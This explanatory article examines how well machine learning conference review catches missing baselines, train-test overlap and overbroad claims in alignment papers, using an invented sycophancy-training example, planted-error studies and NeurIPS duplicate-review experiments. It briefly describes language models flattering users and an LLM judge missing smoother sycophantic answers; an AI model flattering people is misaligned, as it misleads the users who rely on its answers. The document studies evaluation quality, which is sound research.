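# How well machine learning peer review catches evaluation flaws in papers on alignment methods

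## How conference review works and which flaws it should catch

In peer review, other researchers check a research paper before a journal or conference publishes it. In machine learning, conferences matter at least as much as journals. Three of the best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Their reviewers read full papers, and a paper they accept has roughly the standing of a journal article in other fields.

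Most formally reviewed papers on alignment methods pass through these conferences. An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system behave as its developers or users intend, for example by making it more honest or less harmful. Researchers typically train a model with their method, test it, and compare the result with a baseline, which is a simpler or existing method. Three flaws can make that comparison misleading. The first is a missing baseline, where researchers leave out an obvious comparison or run it so poorly that the new method looks better than it is. The second is train-test overlap (also called leakage or contamination), where test items or near copies of them were in the training data, so the model gets credit for memorized answers. The third is an unsupported claim, where researchers draw a conclusion that goes further than the experiments allow. All three also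 occur outside alignment research. Whether reviewers catch them depends first on what the reviewers have to read, how much time they have, and who listens to them.

### One review cycle

ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a trial of reviewing rules at that conference. ICML had received 6,538 submissions in 2023. The 2026 conference had 17,886 reviewers and accepted 26.6% of the papers. NeurIPS submissions also grew, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) lists recruiting enough reviewers as one of the resulting difficulties.

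Authors first submit an anonymous PDF, which for ICML 2026 was due by January 28. The main body could be up to eight pages, followed by unlimited references and appendices, and authors could attach code and data as separate files. Meanwhile, reviewers looked through lists of submissions and "bid" on those they wanted to review. The organisers then assigned papers using both the bids and computed scores for how well each paper matched each reviewer's expertise.

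Reviewers are researchers, often junior ones. ICML asked them to have the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. Many had not volunteered, because the conference required most submissions to supply a qualified author as a reviewer. Each reviewer was expected to review about five or six papers in four weeks, from February 12 to March 12.

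An area chair, normally someone at least as senior as an assistant professor, oversees a paper's reviewers and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICML told its area chairs to check that every paper had four qualified reviewers, to secure at least three good reviews, and to find emergency reviewers when someone failed to submit a review. It also discouraged them from collecting five or more reviews. The main track received 90,822 reviews for 23,918 papers, an average of 3.8 per paper.

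ICML's *LLM Policy* required reviewers to read the entire body of the paper, "but not necessarily appendices and supplementary ...". NeurIPS and ICLR had equivalent rules. ICML therefore required authors to put anything critical to the evaluation in the main body. In alignment papers, as in others, the exact prompts, the baseline settings and the method for building the test set easily end up in an appendix, and a reviewer could meet every obligation without opening it.

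ICML's review form asked for a summary, a discussion of strengths and weaknesses, and ratings from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation, significance and originality. Soundness, the relevant rating here, covers whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the experiments are well designed, and whether the authors are candid about weaknesses. Reviewers then gave an overall recommendation from 1 to 6 and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. A reviewer who chose 3 for confidence was "fairly confident" but also stated that "math/other details were not carefully checked", which shows that the organisers regarded a review without careful checking of details as normal and usable. In the papers that Kim and colleagues compared, confidence averaged between 3.5 and 3.6. This average does not measure how much checking went on, because some reviewers who chose 4 will have checked the details and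 some who chose 3 may be modest.

At ICML, authors received their reviews on March 24 and could submit a written rebuttal. The reviewer could then send one follow-up and the authors one more, each of up to 5,000 characters. After that, the reviewers and the area chair discussed the paper privately, and each reviewer wrote a final justification. By April 13 the area chair had to submit a meta-review, which weighs the reviews and the discussion and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs checked the recommendations, especially for borderline papers, and the program chairs, who run the whole process, made the final decisions. Authors learned the result on April 30, about three months after submission. The rules did not require anyone to run the authors' code or open their data at any stage.

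### Three flaws in one invented paper

Suppose a paper proposes a training method to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. All figures in this example are invented. The authors test a model on 1,000 prompts, and it gives sycophantic answers to 40% of them before training and 22% after. They conclude that their method "makes models honest".

The reader doesn't know that 300 of the 1,000 prompts were also in the training data. The trained model gives sycophantic answers to 6% of those prompts and 29% of the other 700 (18 plus 203, or 221 in 1,000, which rounds to the published 22%). The paper also doesn't test the simplest alternative, which is to leave the model untrained and add one line before each prompt telling it not to flatter the user. This gives a rate of 25% on the 700 prompts that weren't in the training data.

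| Test prompts | Untrained model | Trained with the new method | Untrained model with a one-line instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 that were in the training data | 40% | 6% | not needed |
| 700 that were not | 40% | 29% | 25% |
| All 1,000, as published | 40% | 22% | never tried |

Removing the overlapping prompts reduces the published improvement from 18 percentage points to 11. The one-sentence instruction achieves 15. With 700 prompts, a gap of four points could still be chance, so the instruction may not be better than the method. But the results no longer support recommending the training, since the instruction does about as well and needs no training. The authors also measured only one kind of flattery, in one model on one set of prompts. This doesn't show that the method improves honesty in general, because a model that stops flattering people can still invent references.

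An attentive reviewer with some knowledge of the field can find two of these problems from the PDF alone. The results table has no row for a prompted model, which anyone who has worked with language models knows to try first. The reviewer can spot the overbroad conclusion by comparing the last sentence of the abstract with the description of the test.

Overlap between the training and test data is harder to detect from the paper. Authors may write in good faith that they tested on 1,000 held-out prompts, and a reviewer can't tell from that sentence whether it is true. Someone has to compare the training file with the test file, looking for near copies as well as exact ones. Sometimes the PDF offers a hint, such as both sets coming from the same public collection. A reviewer can then ask about overlap, but has to take the answer on trust.

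A badly tuned baseline also tends to be hard to spot. If the authors had included the one-line instruction but worded it clumsily and obtained 36%, the table would have looked complete. A model review that ICLR gives its reviewers, of a reinforcement learning paper, shows what a reviewer can suspect without the files. The reviewer noticed that the standard method won on the game for which its default settings were made but lost on two smaller problems, and wondered whether the authors had failed to tune it for those. The reviewer also objected that one experiment used the same step size for all methods, which may favor the new one, and quoted a sentence from the paper as an "over-claim not supported by the results". The over-claim and the equal step size were visible in the paper, but only the authors or a rerun could settle whether the standard method was poorly tuned.

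Conference instructions cover the three flaws unevenly. ICML's 2025 review form had a separate question about which claims lacked convincing evidence and why, but in 2026 ICML moved this point into the general discussion of soundness. NeurIPS listed well-supported claims among its marks of quality, right after technical soundness. Its instructions to area chairs gave "a critical baseline that is missing" as an example of a core issue to raise with the authors. The ICML 2026 form had no question about train-test overlap, so reviewers had to think of it unprompted.

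Other rules narrow what counts as a missing baseline. An ICLR 2026 reviewer could point out that a stronger method existed, but could not reject the paper for omitting it if that method had appeared only as a preprint or within the two months before the deadline. NeurIPS treated preprints like any other publication and exempted work that appeared after March 1, 2026. These exemptions are reasonable, since authors cannot compare against everything, but they also let a paper omit the comparison that a practitioner most wants. They do not cover the one-line instruction, because it does not depend on any publication.

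### From noticing to fixing

Under the rules above, one of three to five reviewers must notice a flaw before anything can be done about it. Each reviewer has four or five other papers to review and may read only the paper's body of eight or nine pages. ICML advised reviewers to consider whether the experiments really test the hypotheses and whether the claims follow from the results, and acknowledged that this is often the most time-consuming part of reviewing.

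A reviewer who notices a flaw must then report it clearly enough for others to act on. Reviews at ICML 2026 averaged around 3,500 characters, perhaps 550 words, including the summary, praise, criticism and questions. ICML suggested asking three to five key questions, limited to matters likely to change the evaluation. A reviewer who half suspects overlap and has five firmer complaints may well leave it out, or write only that "the evaluation could be stronger", which doesn't commit the authors to any specific change.

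Next, the area chair has to believe the report. The 1,728 area chairs handled 24,661 submissions, an average of about 14 each. An area chair who receives one review alleging a fatal gap and three praising the experiments must decide who is right. ICML told area chairs to go by the content of reviews, not average scores, which helps a lone reviewer with a good argument. But it also allowed them to discount a review when the authors gave a reasonable rebuttal and the reviewer did not adequately respond, so they could discount a correct objection because the reviewer who raised it stopped answering.

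The last step is to repair the paper, which in the invented example would mean dropping the 300 prompts, adding the instruction to the table and rewriting the conclusion. Conferences differ over when authors may make such changes and whether they must. ICLR let authors revise the paper during the discussion, so that reviewers could look at the new version before the decision. ICML and NeurIPS did not, but authors could describe changes and new results in the rebuttal and put them into the final version after acceptance. NeurIPS stated that it expected these updates. ICML let authors decide whether to make the changes that reviewers suggested, provided that the essential content stayed the same. Correcting the sycophancy paper would be hard to reconcile with that condition, because its result would change from a clear success to a method that does no better than a sentence of instructions.

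Losses accumulate over the four steps. If each step succeeded for 80% of the flaws that reached it (again an invented figure), authors would correct about 41% of flaws. An area chair who believes a serious objection may reject the paper, which keeps the flaw out of the conference's proceedings but doesn't correct it. ICML allows authors to post preprints before and during review, so the paper may already be in circulation, and the authors can submit it to the next conference, where new reviewers start from the beginning.

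### What makes alignment papers harder to check

Everything so far applies to any machine learning paper with experiments. Alignment papers add their own difficulties, and the most basic is that many of their targets have no ground truth. Everyone can agree when a model has added two numbers wrongly. Some sycophancy is just as clear, as when a model agrees with a false date that the user asserted. But someone has to decide how much praise for a mediocre poem is too much, and it is often the same people who designed the method. A reviewer who doubts their decision has no correct answer to check it against.

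Authors often use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's outputs. This lets them score thousands of answers, but the judge may itself be wrong. Suppose that in the invented paper the judge recognises every sycophantic answer in the blunt style of the untrained model but only 55% of those in the smoother style of the trained one. The measured rate then falls from 40% to 22%, although the model flatters people just as often as before. To detect this, a reviewer would need to read a good sample of answers from both models, but the PDF will contain a handful at most. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) treats the reliability of LLM judges as contested, and its audit of eleven alignment benchmarks therefore includes one that tests judges.

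Results also depend on the base model, the existing model to which authors apply their method. In a small experiment from the same paper, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models four set-ups, from a plain chatbot to a prompt that told the model to help users verify its answers. Trained coders then scored 180 transcripts without knowing which set-up had produced them. The verification prompt raised one model to the top of the scale but did not change another's score. The experiment covered only one behaviour, used a coarse scale and involved prompting rather than training, but it suggests that carrying a baseline over from one paper to another is risky. The one-line instruction that gives 25% on one model might give 38% on the next, so a reviewer cannot fill in the missing baseline in the table from memory, or directly compare the headline figures of two papers that use different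 base models. The base model also makes overlap harder to check, because if its developer has not published the training data, even the authors cannot tell whether the test prompts were in it.

The computing power needed for training also limits what reviewers can reasonably request. Authors could run a prompting baseline within a two-week rebuttal period, but a comparison with another training method, repeated a few times to rule out luck, may require several full training runs. NeurIPS reminded reviewers that authors may lack the computing power for significant experiments at short notice, and ICLR wanted any additional experiments to be limited in scope. This is fair, but it means that a considerate reviewer sometimes won't request the most informative experiment. Reviewers can't do the work themselves either. NeurIPS capped the file of code and data at 100 megabytes, while the weights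 of a model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 14,000 megabytes. Authors can link to anonymous copies elsewhere, but someone must then have the hardware to load them, and independently reproducing the training would take far more computing power.

Finally, a test score may be weak evidence of how a system behaves in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues express this as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where the behaviour *B* of a deployed system depends on the model's weights *M*, the scaffolding *S* around it (prompts, memory, tools, interface) and the context *C* (users, task, oversight). An evaluation of *M* alone cannot determine *B* unless *S* and *C* are fixed or irrelevant. They imagine two versions of a medical assistant with identical weights. One answers a question about drug interactions at once, and the other must first ask about the patient's medications and allergies.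 The difference would matter a great deal to a doctor, but no test of the weights alone can detect it.

In their audit, none of the eleven benchmarks scored whether a model helps users check its answers. The coders worked from the benchmarks' published descriptions and did not test models for this part, so the audit shows what the benchmarks leave unmeasured, not how badly deployed systems behave. The logical point does not depend on the audit, and it applies directly to unsupported claims. A strict reviewer who accepted it could object to almost any claim that an alignment method makes models safer or more honest. A lenient reviewer would read such claims as shorthand for a better score on the test. The evidence in the invented paper does not support "makes models honest" on either reading. But two competent reviewers could look at the same results and disagree about whether a milder claim,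 such as "reduces sycophancy in language models", is a flaw to report.

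## Experiments that plant errors in papers and count how many reviewers find

Researchers can directly measure how often reviewers notice a flaw by putting a known mistake, called a planted error, into a paper and sending it to reviewers. The share of reviewers who report the error is the detection rate. Because the experimenters wrote the errors themselves, they know how many the reviewers missed. Researchers can't know this when they study unaltered papers, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in them.

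### One review in 79

The most direct test in machine learning comes from Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies peer review. Shah described the set-up in the slides for a NeurIPS session, *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). In 2022–24, working with the program chairs of a leading AI conference, Shah's team wrote a paper and made three variants of it, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. All three errors were in the main text, so reviewers could not miss them just by skipping the appendices. The conference's review process produced 79 reviews. Only one identified an inserted flaw, according to Kim and colleagues, whose team included Shah.

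*Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025) gives more detail from Shah's seminar at Johns Hopkins University. Of the 79 reviewers, 54 made no comment on the flawed part, 19 thought it was sound, and one wrote that it "looks really fishy". The other five are unaccounted for, but some may have expressed milder doubts, because the slides have a category for reviewers who questioned the erroneous part, with a note that one "said both". If all five did, still only six of the 79 reviewers (8%) questioned the error.

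The two accounts also differ on what the reviewers read. Makkuni describes three different papers, with a blatant error, a less apparent one and an extremely subtle one, and gives the breakdown for the blatant error. According to the slides, the 79 reviews covered all variants of a single paper. If the slides are right, the errors varied in difficulty, and reviewers may have found the easiest in a few percent of reviews and the hardest in none. Neither account specifies what the errors were, but at least one cannot have been very obscure, because GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, found it every time.

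One detection is also too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. Even if all 79 reviewers had faced equally difficult errors, a 95% confidence interval around 1 in 79 would run from almost zero to about 7%. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a detection rate of 1% from one of 5%, but it does rule out that most reviewers would have caught these errors.

### Nine errors in a medical paper

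Medical journals ran such experiments earlier and with many more reviewers. In the largest, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent the same three test papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, over the course of the study. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors of method. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on the failings of peer review, the experimenters made the test papers by weakening articles already accepted for publication.

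On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Reviewers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, so it was not unusual for one to find four or five errors, or to find one or none.

Reviewers were best at finding biased randomization. A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance, and if something interferes with that, the groups may differ before treatment starts. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported this error, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers. Finding the error may have led reviewers to recommend rejection, or reviewers who already disliked the paper may have looked harder for errors. But some reviewers read a paper with nine major errors and did not recommend rejecting it. Schroter and colleagues singled out errors about the study's context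 as ones that editors should not expect reviewers to catch.

The experiment also tested training by randomly assigning reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. Both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but the benefit had disappeared six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open review in biology. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so some of the benefit may have come from harsher judgement rather than closer reading. The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that the trained reviewers spent about 117 minutes on a review and the untrained reviewers about 109, a difference small enough to be chance. It pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the overall quality of reviews,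 although the trials' results varied considerably. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, covered ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. Short courses are unlikely to raise the detection rate from 29% to 80%.

Another medical experiment tested whether reviewers notice unsupported claims, one of the three flaws that matter here. Researchers sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors, and 68% did not realize that its results failed to support its conclusions. This implies that about 32% did notice, a low rate for a flaw visible in the paper itself. The 68% figure comes second-hand from *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, a later survey of reviewers.

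### From one reviewer to four

A conference paper has several reviewers, and it may be enough if one of them finds the flaw. Suppose that each reviewer reports a given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each then misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *m* reviewers miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

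In the first BMJ paper, the chance that a single reviewer reports the average major error is 2.58/9, or 0.287. If four reviewers miss errors independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.713⁴, about 0.26, so the chance that at least one reports it is 74%. In the machine learning experiment, the chance for a single reviewer is 1/79, and the same calculation gives 5%.

| Detection rate taken from | One reviewer | Three | Four | Five |
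|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning conference, 1 of 79 | 1% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| The same, if 6 of 79 questioned the error | 8% | 21% | 27% | 33% |
| BMJ trial, average major error in the first paper | 29% | 64% | 74% | 82% |
| Fictitious medical manuscript, unsupported conclusion | 32% | 69% | 79% | 85% |

Adding reviewers helps little unless each has a fair chance of finding the flaw. At the BMJ rate, three reviewers are enough for a better than even chance that at least one finds it, while at a rate of 1 in 79, a conference would need 55.

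In Shah's experiment, 19 of the 79 reviewers thought the flawed part was sound. By the same formula, an area chair who received four of these reviews would have a 67% chance of reading at least one that endorsed the flawed part and a 5% chance of reading at least one that identified the flaw. Even when a reviewer found the flaw, another reviewer of the same paper would often have endorsed the flawed part.

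These calculations assume independence, which fails in practice, mainly because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose that 55% of reviewers catch each easy flaw, 2% catch each hard one, and the two kinds are equally common (invented figures). The average detection rate is 28.5%, which the formula turns into 74% for four reviewers. But four reviewers would catch 96% of the easy flaws and only 8% of the hard ones, or 52% overall, because the extra reviewers mostly find the easy flaws again. The BMJ figure of 74% averages over nine errors that reviewers found at quite different rates, so it overestimates the share of major errors that four reviewers would find between them.

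Reviewers of the same paper may also miss the same flaws, because conferences choose them for similar expertise and people in one specialty have often learned the same habits. If everyone in a subfield compares new methods with the same poorly tuned baseline, four specialists may all accept the comparison where an outsider would object. Whole committees can miss serious problems. At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees handled some of the papers. In four cases, one committee accepted a paper that the conference later rejected over what it considered a fatal flaw, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

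Reviewers also differ in how much they find. If all BMJ reviewers had been equally good and had found each error independently of the rest, the standard deviation of the number of errors found in the first paper would have been at most about 1.4. It was 1.9, so reviewers who found one error tended to find others too. The formula still holds if a conference assigns careful and careless reviewers at random, because it needs only the average chance of detection. But if careless reviewers end up together, for example in a fast-growing area that is short of experienced people, errors in that area's papers are less likely to be caught than the average suggests.

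Discussion among reviewers could instead raise the chance of catching an error, because a reviewer with a vague suspicion may look again after reading a colleague's comment. The formula doesn't include this effect. But discussion can't help when no reviewer has a suspicion to begin with, which would usually be the case at a detection rate near 1%.

### Why the two rates are so far apart

The average BMJ error was more than 20 times as likely to be found as the errors in the machine learning paper. The experiments differed in almost everything besides the reviewers' field, so this doesn't mean that medical reviewers are 20 times better.

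The BMJ errors concerned standard methods. Most medical researchers learn how a randomized trial should work, so a reviewer can notice where a paper departs from that design. Shah's team put its errors into claimed key contributions, which are supposed to be new. Reviewers may therefore have had to check an unfamiliar argument or experiment with no standard design to compare it with. This probably explains much of the difference, but it is hard to be sure without knowing what the errors were.

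The number of errors matters too, but its effect is harder to predict. Nine major errors in one paper could raise the measured rate by making a reviewer suspicious enough to read more closely. They could also lower it, because a reviewer who has found three serious problems has ample reason to recommend rejection and may stop there, scoring three out of nine even if they could have found more. With a single planted error, the reviewer may have no reason to look more closely, and a review that omits that error counts as a miss even if it lists five real but minor weaknesses.

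Working conditions may also have contributed. The BMJ reviewers were taking part in a study of how well they reviewed and spent almost two hours per paper, while Shah's reviewers had an ordinary conference workload and several criteria to rate. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a test of error-finding by AI models, cites evidence that people judge each criterion less well when they judge several at once. Neither the BMJ experiment nor Shah's isolated the effect of workload, so its size is unknown.

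The detection rate to expect for a typical alignment paper probably depends on the flaw. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one is a familiar experimental design, and a missing control there resembles the BMJ errors. A mistake in a new training objective, or in a new way of measuring honesty, is closer to the errors Shah's team planted.

### Planted errors and real ones

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because changing one passage can leave contradictions elsewhere in the paper. If an experimenter alters the description of an experiment but not its results table, an alert reader may notice the mismatch without understanding the science. Xi and colleagues had to filter out such contradictions when they used language models to insert errors into papers accepted at ICML. Authors often carry an honest mistake consistently through the whole paper, so there is no contradiction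 to notice.

Planted errors may be harder to find than naturally occurring ones. Experimenters often make a small change to a good paper, and the competent work around it gives reviewers no reason for suspicion. A real paper with one serious error may have other signs of carelessness. The starting paper can also contain genuine errors that the experimenters don't know about, and a reviewer who reports one gets no credit.

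Two medical studies suggest that reviewers are no better at finding real flaws than planted ones. Reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials, according to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*. In another study, mentioned on an NHS page about peer review, 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. Both detection rates are below the BMJ's 29%, but they are not directly comparable with it, because reviewers might notice a minor omission and decide not to mention it, and the 39 discrepancies may not all have been major errors.

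Experimenters also have to make sure that a planted error is really an error. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Tampered ML* while building a test for AI models. They had a language model introduce one flaw into each of a set of experiment plans from published machine learning papers. People with graduate training in machine learning then checked 210 pairs of original and altered plans. Even after reading an explanation of each intended flaw, they accepted only 166 as valid. In most of the other 44 cases, they agreed that the method had changed but not that it had become clearly worse. The sample had an unusually high share of difficult cases, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the flaws in the full test are valid.

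When a planted error is disputable, experimenters may count reviewers who reasonably disagree that it is an error as having missed it. In the BMJ trial, one such error among nine would change the average only slightly. Shah's experiment had only three errors, so one disputable error could affect a third of the reviews. But it could not explain the overall result, because most reviewers did not discuss the flawed part.

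Some of the 54 reviewers who did not report the error may still have had doubts, perhaps keeping them back because they were unsure or did not want to look foolish. This seems unlikely for most of them, since the error affected a key contribution and would have been the most important thing to raise. For an editor, it hardly matters whether reviewers missed the flaw or chose not to mention it, because either way the people who make the decision do not hear about it.

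Counting only detections favors reviewers who object to everything, because they will find many planted errors while also raising many false alarms. It also credits vague objections. The one successful reviewer in Shah's experiment called the flawed part "fishy", which counts as a detection, but an area chair could not tell from this word alone what was wrong or what the authors should do about it. If the experiment had counted only reviews that explained the error well enough for someone to correct it, the result might have been zero.

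Finally, three errors in variants of one paper cannot represent machine learning research, and the slides list generalizability as an important limitation. Repeating the experiment with dozens of papers would give a better estimate, but it would take up reviewers' time with papers that nobody intends to publish. It would also need cooperation from conference organisers and, as in Shah's case, approval from an ethics board.

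### Missing baselines and train-test overlap

No published experiment appears to have removed a baseline from a paper, or introduced overlap between its training and test data, and counted how many human reviewers noticed. The detection rates for these two flaws are therefore unknown, and the rate for unsupported claims comes from a medical manuscript.

The nearest substitute is the test that Ebadian and colleagues built. Its planted flaws include baselines that do not match the claim, comparisons in which one method gets more tuning than another, and data leakage, which makes up 2.8% of the items. Reviewers have no sound version of a paper to compare it with, but the people who checked these items saw the original and altered plans side by side, with the differences highlighted, and knew that one had been altered. Ebadian and colleagues therefore caution that their study does not measure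 how well people find flaws unaided.

A missing baseline may be hard to notice because it is an omission. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no system caught were all deletions. People could have the same weakness, since an absent experiment leaves nothing on the page to question. But reviewers in machine learning have often run similar experiments and know which comparisons to expect, so they might find missing baselines more often than the errors in Shah's paper.

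Train-test overlap would be hard to test by planting errors, because the result would depend on how much the experimenters revealed. A hint in the paper would make the experiment a test of whether reviewers recognize a warning sign, but without a hint they couldn't detect the overlap from the paper alone, so a detection rate of zero wouldn't reflect their care or skill. A fair test would have to include the training and test files with the paper and record whether any reviewer opened them.

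## What papers reviewed twice reveal about missed flaws

Planted errors only measure how well reviewers find the mistakes that experimenters think of. A conference can also test its reviewers on real papers, as NeurIPS has done twice, by sending the same submission to two committees that don't know about each other and comparing their decisions and reviews. If only one committee reports a flaw, either the other committee missed it or the report is wrong. There is no list of true flaws to settle which, but the papers, reviewers and workload are those of an ordinary conference.

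### The experiments of 2014 and 2021

In 2014, the program chairs of NeurIPS (then called NIPS), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions for review by two separate committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had experts in every subject. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. Before seeing the results, Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%. Reviewers did not know which papers were duplicates, but area chairs did. Lawrence acknowledged in a talk, *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, that the area chairs may have favored those papers slightly.

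The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on 882 papers and did not tell the area chairs either. Each copy had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. The committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23.0%.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew the paper after seeing the reviews | left out | 118 |
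| Total | 166 | 882 |

The 118 withdrawn papers count as agreement in the 2021 figure, although no committee reached a decision on them. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) left them out and found that committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%, almost the same rate as in 2014.

Authors whose papers were duplicated in the 2021 experiment knew about it by the time they wrote their rebuttals, and some replied in detail only to the committee that had given them higher scores. This could have made the committees look more divided. For 50 papers, authors commented only on the copy with the higher average score. The conference accepted just two of those papers, so ignoring one copy entirely, the most visible form of neglect, can explain very few of the 203 splits between committees.

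### How often committees would disagree by chance

Even committees that drew lots would agree about many papers, because both would reject most of them. Suppose each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers at random. The chance that the first accepts a given paper and the second rejects it is *a*(1 − *a*), and the chance of the reverse is the same. The expected share of split decisions is therefore

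2*a*(1 − *a*).

In 2021, the two committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average. If each had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. They actually disagreed on 23.0%, about a third less. In 2014, the acceptance rate was about 25%, so the disagreement rate expected by chance was 37.5%, and the actual rate was 31% below that. Excluding withdrawn papers raises the 2021 acceptance rate to 26.2% and the disagreement expected by chance to 38.7%, and the actual disagreement rate is then also 31% below chance.

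So the committees responded to something they both recognized in the papers, but their 77% agreement was only modestly higher than the 65% expected if both had chosen at random.

### Why half of the accepted papers would change

In 2021, one committee accepted 206 of the duplicated papers and the other accepted 195. In 203 of these 401 acceptances, the other committee rejected the same paper, so an accepted paper had a 50.6% chance of rejection by the other committee. If the committees disagree on a share *d* of the papers and accept an average share *a*, this chance is *d*/(2*a*), because each disagreement includes one acceptance. If both committees accepted papers at random, the chance would be 1 − *a*, or 77.3%.

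In 1,363 cases, a committee did not accept a paper, and the other committee accepted it in 14.9% of them (the same 203 papers). A rerun would thus change half of the accepted list but leave most rejected papers rejected. The 2014 experiment gave almost the same result for accepted papers, but the uncertainty is large because it covered only 166 papers. Lawrence calculated that a rerun would have kept between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers.

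Accepting fewer papers would make the list of accepted papers even less stable. In 2021, area chairs marked papers they would be willing to move up or down, and the conference chose the best papers for "spotlights" or talks. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* uses this information to calculate what would have happened with stricter or more generous selection.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same for two lotteries |
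|---|---|---|---|
| Only spotlights and talks | 3.1% | 89% | 97% |
| Without the weakest accepted papers | 16.0% | 63% | 84% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 51% | 77% |
| With the strongest rejected papers | 34.4% | 43% | 66% |

Lawrence's explanation is that a selective conference has many more papers to keep out than to let in, so even a small error rate fills much of the list. In a made-up example where 230 of 1,000 papers deserve acceptance, a committee that accepts all of them plus 3% of the rest lets in 23 undeserving papers, which make up 9% of its list. If only 30 papers deserve acceptance, the same 3% lets in 29 undeserving ones, or about half of the list. Real papers don't divide neatly into deserving and undeserving, and for the many close to the line, a slightly kinder reviewer is enough to change the result. Choosing spotlights may also involve more personal taste, because area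 chairs consider how many people a paper will interest as well as its scores.

Neither NeurIPS nor ICLR has published a newer experiment of this kind, but researchers have used ICLR's public scores to estimate what one would find there. Huang simulated second committees for 2017 to 2025 and found that they would disagree about 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend. When Huang tested the method on NeurIPS 2021, using four reviewers per committee, it gave a disagreement rate of 21.9%, compared with the actual 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates are probably a little low. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, used scores from before any discussion and found that a simulated rerun would keep 56% of the accepted papers in 2023 but only 47% in 2027, for which reviewing began in late 2026. They attribute most of the latest drop to fewer reviews per paper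 and a coarser scoring scale. The two results are compatible, because Huang used final scores, which reviewers had already brought closer together.

### Taste and missed errors

Disagreement about a decision doesn't have to mean that anyone missed a flaw. Two committees can see the same strengths and weaknesses and weigh them differently. Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of this happens by dividing the score *y* that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* into three parts:

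*y*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *f*<sub>*i*</sub> + *b*<sub>*j*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*ij*</sub>.

Here *f* is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, *b* is the reviewer's general generosity or harshness, and *ε* is this reviewer's particular opinion of this paper. Across about 6,000 scores, the variance of *f* was 1.28 and that of *ε* was 1.27. So after correcting for harshness, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. These opinions reflect differences in what reviewers notice as well as differences in taste. If one reviewer gives a low score because a baseline is missing and three others don't notice, the difference is part of *ε*.

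The 2021 chairs showed the area chairs and senior area chairs of split papers the other committee's reviews, asked them what had happened, and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7%, they thought the other committee had been right. The area chairs' markings also suggest many decisions were close. The share of split decisions falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if we don't count cases where an area chair had described changing the decision as acceptable.

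The chairs report that some splits occurred because one committee found a significant issue that the other had missed, such as a methodological flaw, an incorrect proof or close prior work. They don't say how many, and the number can't be worked out from the survey answers. A respondent who stood by an acceptance may have read about the flaw in the other reviews and decided it was minor, and one who called a paper borderline may have accepted it only because nobody on that committee noticed a missing baseline. The respondents may also have been the more diligent chairs, and both committees answered for only 18 papers.

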